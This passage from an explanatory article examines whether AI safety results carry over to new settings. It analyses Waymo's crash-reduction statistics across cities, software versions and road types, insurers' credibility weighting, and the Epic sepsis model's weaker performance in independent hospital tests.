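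On surface streets, this mix mostly favors Waymo. The most prominent fatal types are crashes with pedestrians, crashes between vehicles at intersections and single-vehicle crashes, and Waymo's injury crashes of those types are 93% to 97% below the benchmark. In a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations of human crashes can't include new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

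But neither of the two known deaths fits those types. Waymo's reduction is only 48% for rear-end injury crashes and 59% for secondary crashes, in which a car gets hit after the first impact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. If robotaxis seldom cause deaths, other drivers will cause most of the remaining ones, and the overall reduction could be well below 95%.

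### One average over many versions

All of these figures cover Waymo as a whole, but its software keeps changing. The federal report on the Tempe crash lists version 10 of the fifth-generation system (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2025), and one from July 2026 lists version 11 (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2026). Jang argues that each release abruptly changes the risk an insurer covers, and that a release can do better in some cities than in others.

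Waymo pools all its driverless miles because splitting them reduces statistical power, and it notes that researchers have long pooled several carmakers' emergency braking systems in the same way. Pooling is a reasonable way to test whether the service has prevented crashes so far, but a poor way to notice a bad update. If a release had doubled the injury crash rate over the last 10 million miles, which Waymo now drives in about 18 days, the headline reduction would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

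The published totals can be roughly split into two periods. The study of crashes by time of day implies about 79 injury crashes over the 127 million miles through September 2025, or 0.62 per million. Subtracting these from the current totals leaves about 103 crashes over the next 144 million miles, or 0.71 per million. Chance could easily produce a rise of that size, and the mix of cities changed. The looser federal reporting rule of June 2025 may also have removed some minor injuries from the later count. The split shows no sign of a large change in either direction, but it would miss a small one.

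Recalls show that some faults never appear in injury rates. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 after some had driven into gates and chains, and issued another software recall in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even if no child is crossing, so regulators were right not to wait for an injury. The National Transportation Safety Board has also opened an investigation into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school.

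### Freeways and new cities

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven few miles on them. Including them would require a separate freeway benchmark, because human drivers in the areas that Scanlon and colleagues studied had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. A robotaxi that drove as well as people on freeways would therefore look 41% to 64% safer against a surface-street benchmark. The freeway benchmark also has to be local, since Atlanta's injury crash rate was nearly 3.5 times Phoenix's.

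The headline comparison also leaves out the newest cities. Its 271.3 million miles all come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In July 2026 a car in Miami Beach knocked down a cyclist, who went to hospital with serious injuries, and threw the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a driver running into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Both crashes happened outside the areas in the comparison. Waiting for enough miles before calculating a city's rate is statistically sound, but it means that the comparison never covers a city's first months.

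### When a result carries over

An effect measured in one place holds in another if the AI makes the same difference under the same conditions. In the notation of potential outcomes, with X standing for conditions such as road type, hour and weather:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, new place] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, old place]

Researchers can then reweight the old results to the new place's mix of conditions. This again requires overlap, which is missing for Denver's snow. The system must also be the same, including its software version and maps. The maps matter because Waymo's cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

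It also matters which number the researcher carries over. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes per million miles show why.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
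| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human rates differ by a factor of 3.4 and Waymo's by only 1.7, which suggests that Waymo's crash rate carries over to new cities better than its percentage reduction does. In a city where human drivers have 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, an 82% reduction would mean a Waymo rate of 0.27, lower than Waymo has achieved anywhere. Its usual rate of 0.67 would be a 55% reduction. Some of the spread in the human rates may be measurement error, particularly in San Francisco, so the pattern is more a reason for caution than a basis for a forecast.

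### Austin, and companies that can't be rated

A new city's first results show little, and Austin is a good example. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. The interval runs from 87% fewer crashes to 3.7 times as many. Detecting a 68% reduction, the IIHS figure for all cities, would have taken about 3.7 million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes, though IIHS used a different outcome.

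Insurers have to set a price before those miles exist. Their usual method, called credibility weighting, averages a city's own record with the record of all cities:

estimate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the rate across all cities)

Z runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the city's experience. In Jang's model of four Waymo cities, Z was only 0.12 to 0.46, so most of each city's estimate came from outside its own record. Giving Austin's early record the lowest of those weights would change its estimate from 3% more crashes to about 59% fewer. Combining cities predicted results much better than treating each one separately. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar streets, but estimated that it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage.

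The method can make a forecast look more certain than the data justify. With standard starting assumptions, Jang's forecasts for cities with no record ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang adopted tighter assumptions, which partly explain the narrower forecasts.

None of this helps with a company that publishes no mileage. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had ten crashes by the end of 2024 that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable or possibly reportable. Human drivers would have had ten such crashes in about 2.5 million miles, but as with Cruise, outsiders can't tell whether Zoox drove more or less than that. Waymo's record can't substitute for Zoox's, because Waymo and Cruise had opposite results in the same city.

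### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals encountered the transfer problem with the sepsis score built into Epic's electronic records. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2021. At the alert level they studied, it caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Hadweh and colleagues cite these figures as a warning against adopting such tools before independent validation. The Michigan accuracy figure mentioned earlier comes from the same test.

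Part of such a gap can arise without any change in the software, because the share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of septic patients flagged, and specificity is the share of other patients not flagged, which was 83% at Michigan. About 7% of the Michigan patients had sepsis, so 12% of flagged patients had it. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, 33% of flagged patients would have it if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

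Prevalence can't explain the missed patients, however. A later Michigan study, from 2024, suggests one cause. The score ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time, against 50% for chance, when they used predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the score's apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such a score can look accurate in the developer's records and still give staff little new information.

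Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. The newer version relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders, uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and lets a hospital train it on its own patients. Local training should reduce the loss of accuracy when the model moves to a new hospital, but it makes the software slightly different at each one, so a test at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model performs at another. Alerts also save lives only if staff respond to them, and local training can't transfer that response between hospitals. After COMPOSER was introduced at two hospitals, deaths fell significantly at only one, even though the same team ran it with the same protocol at both.
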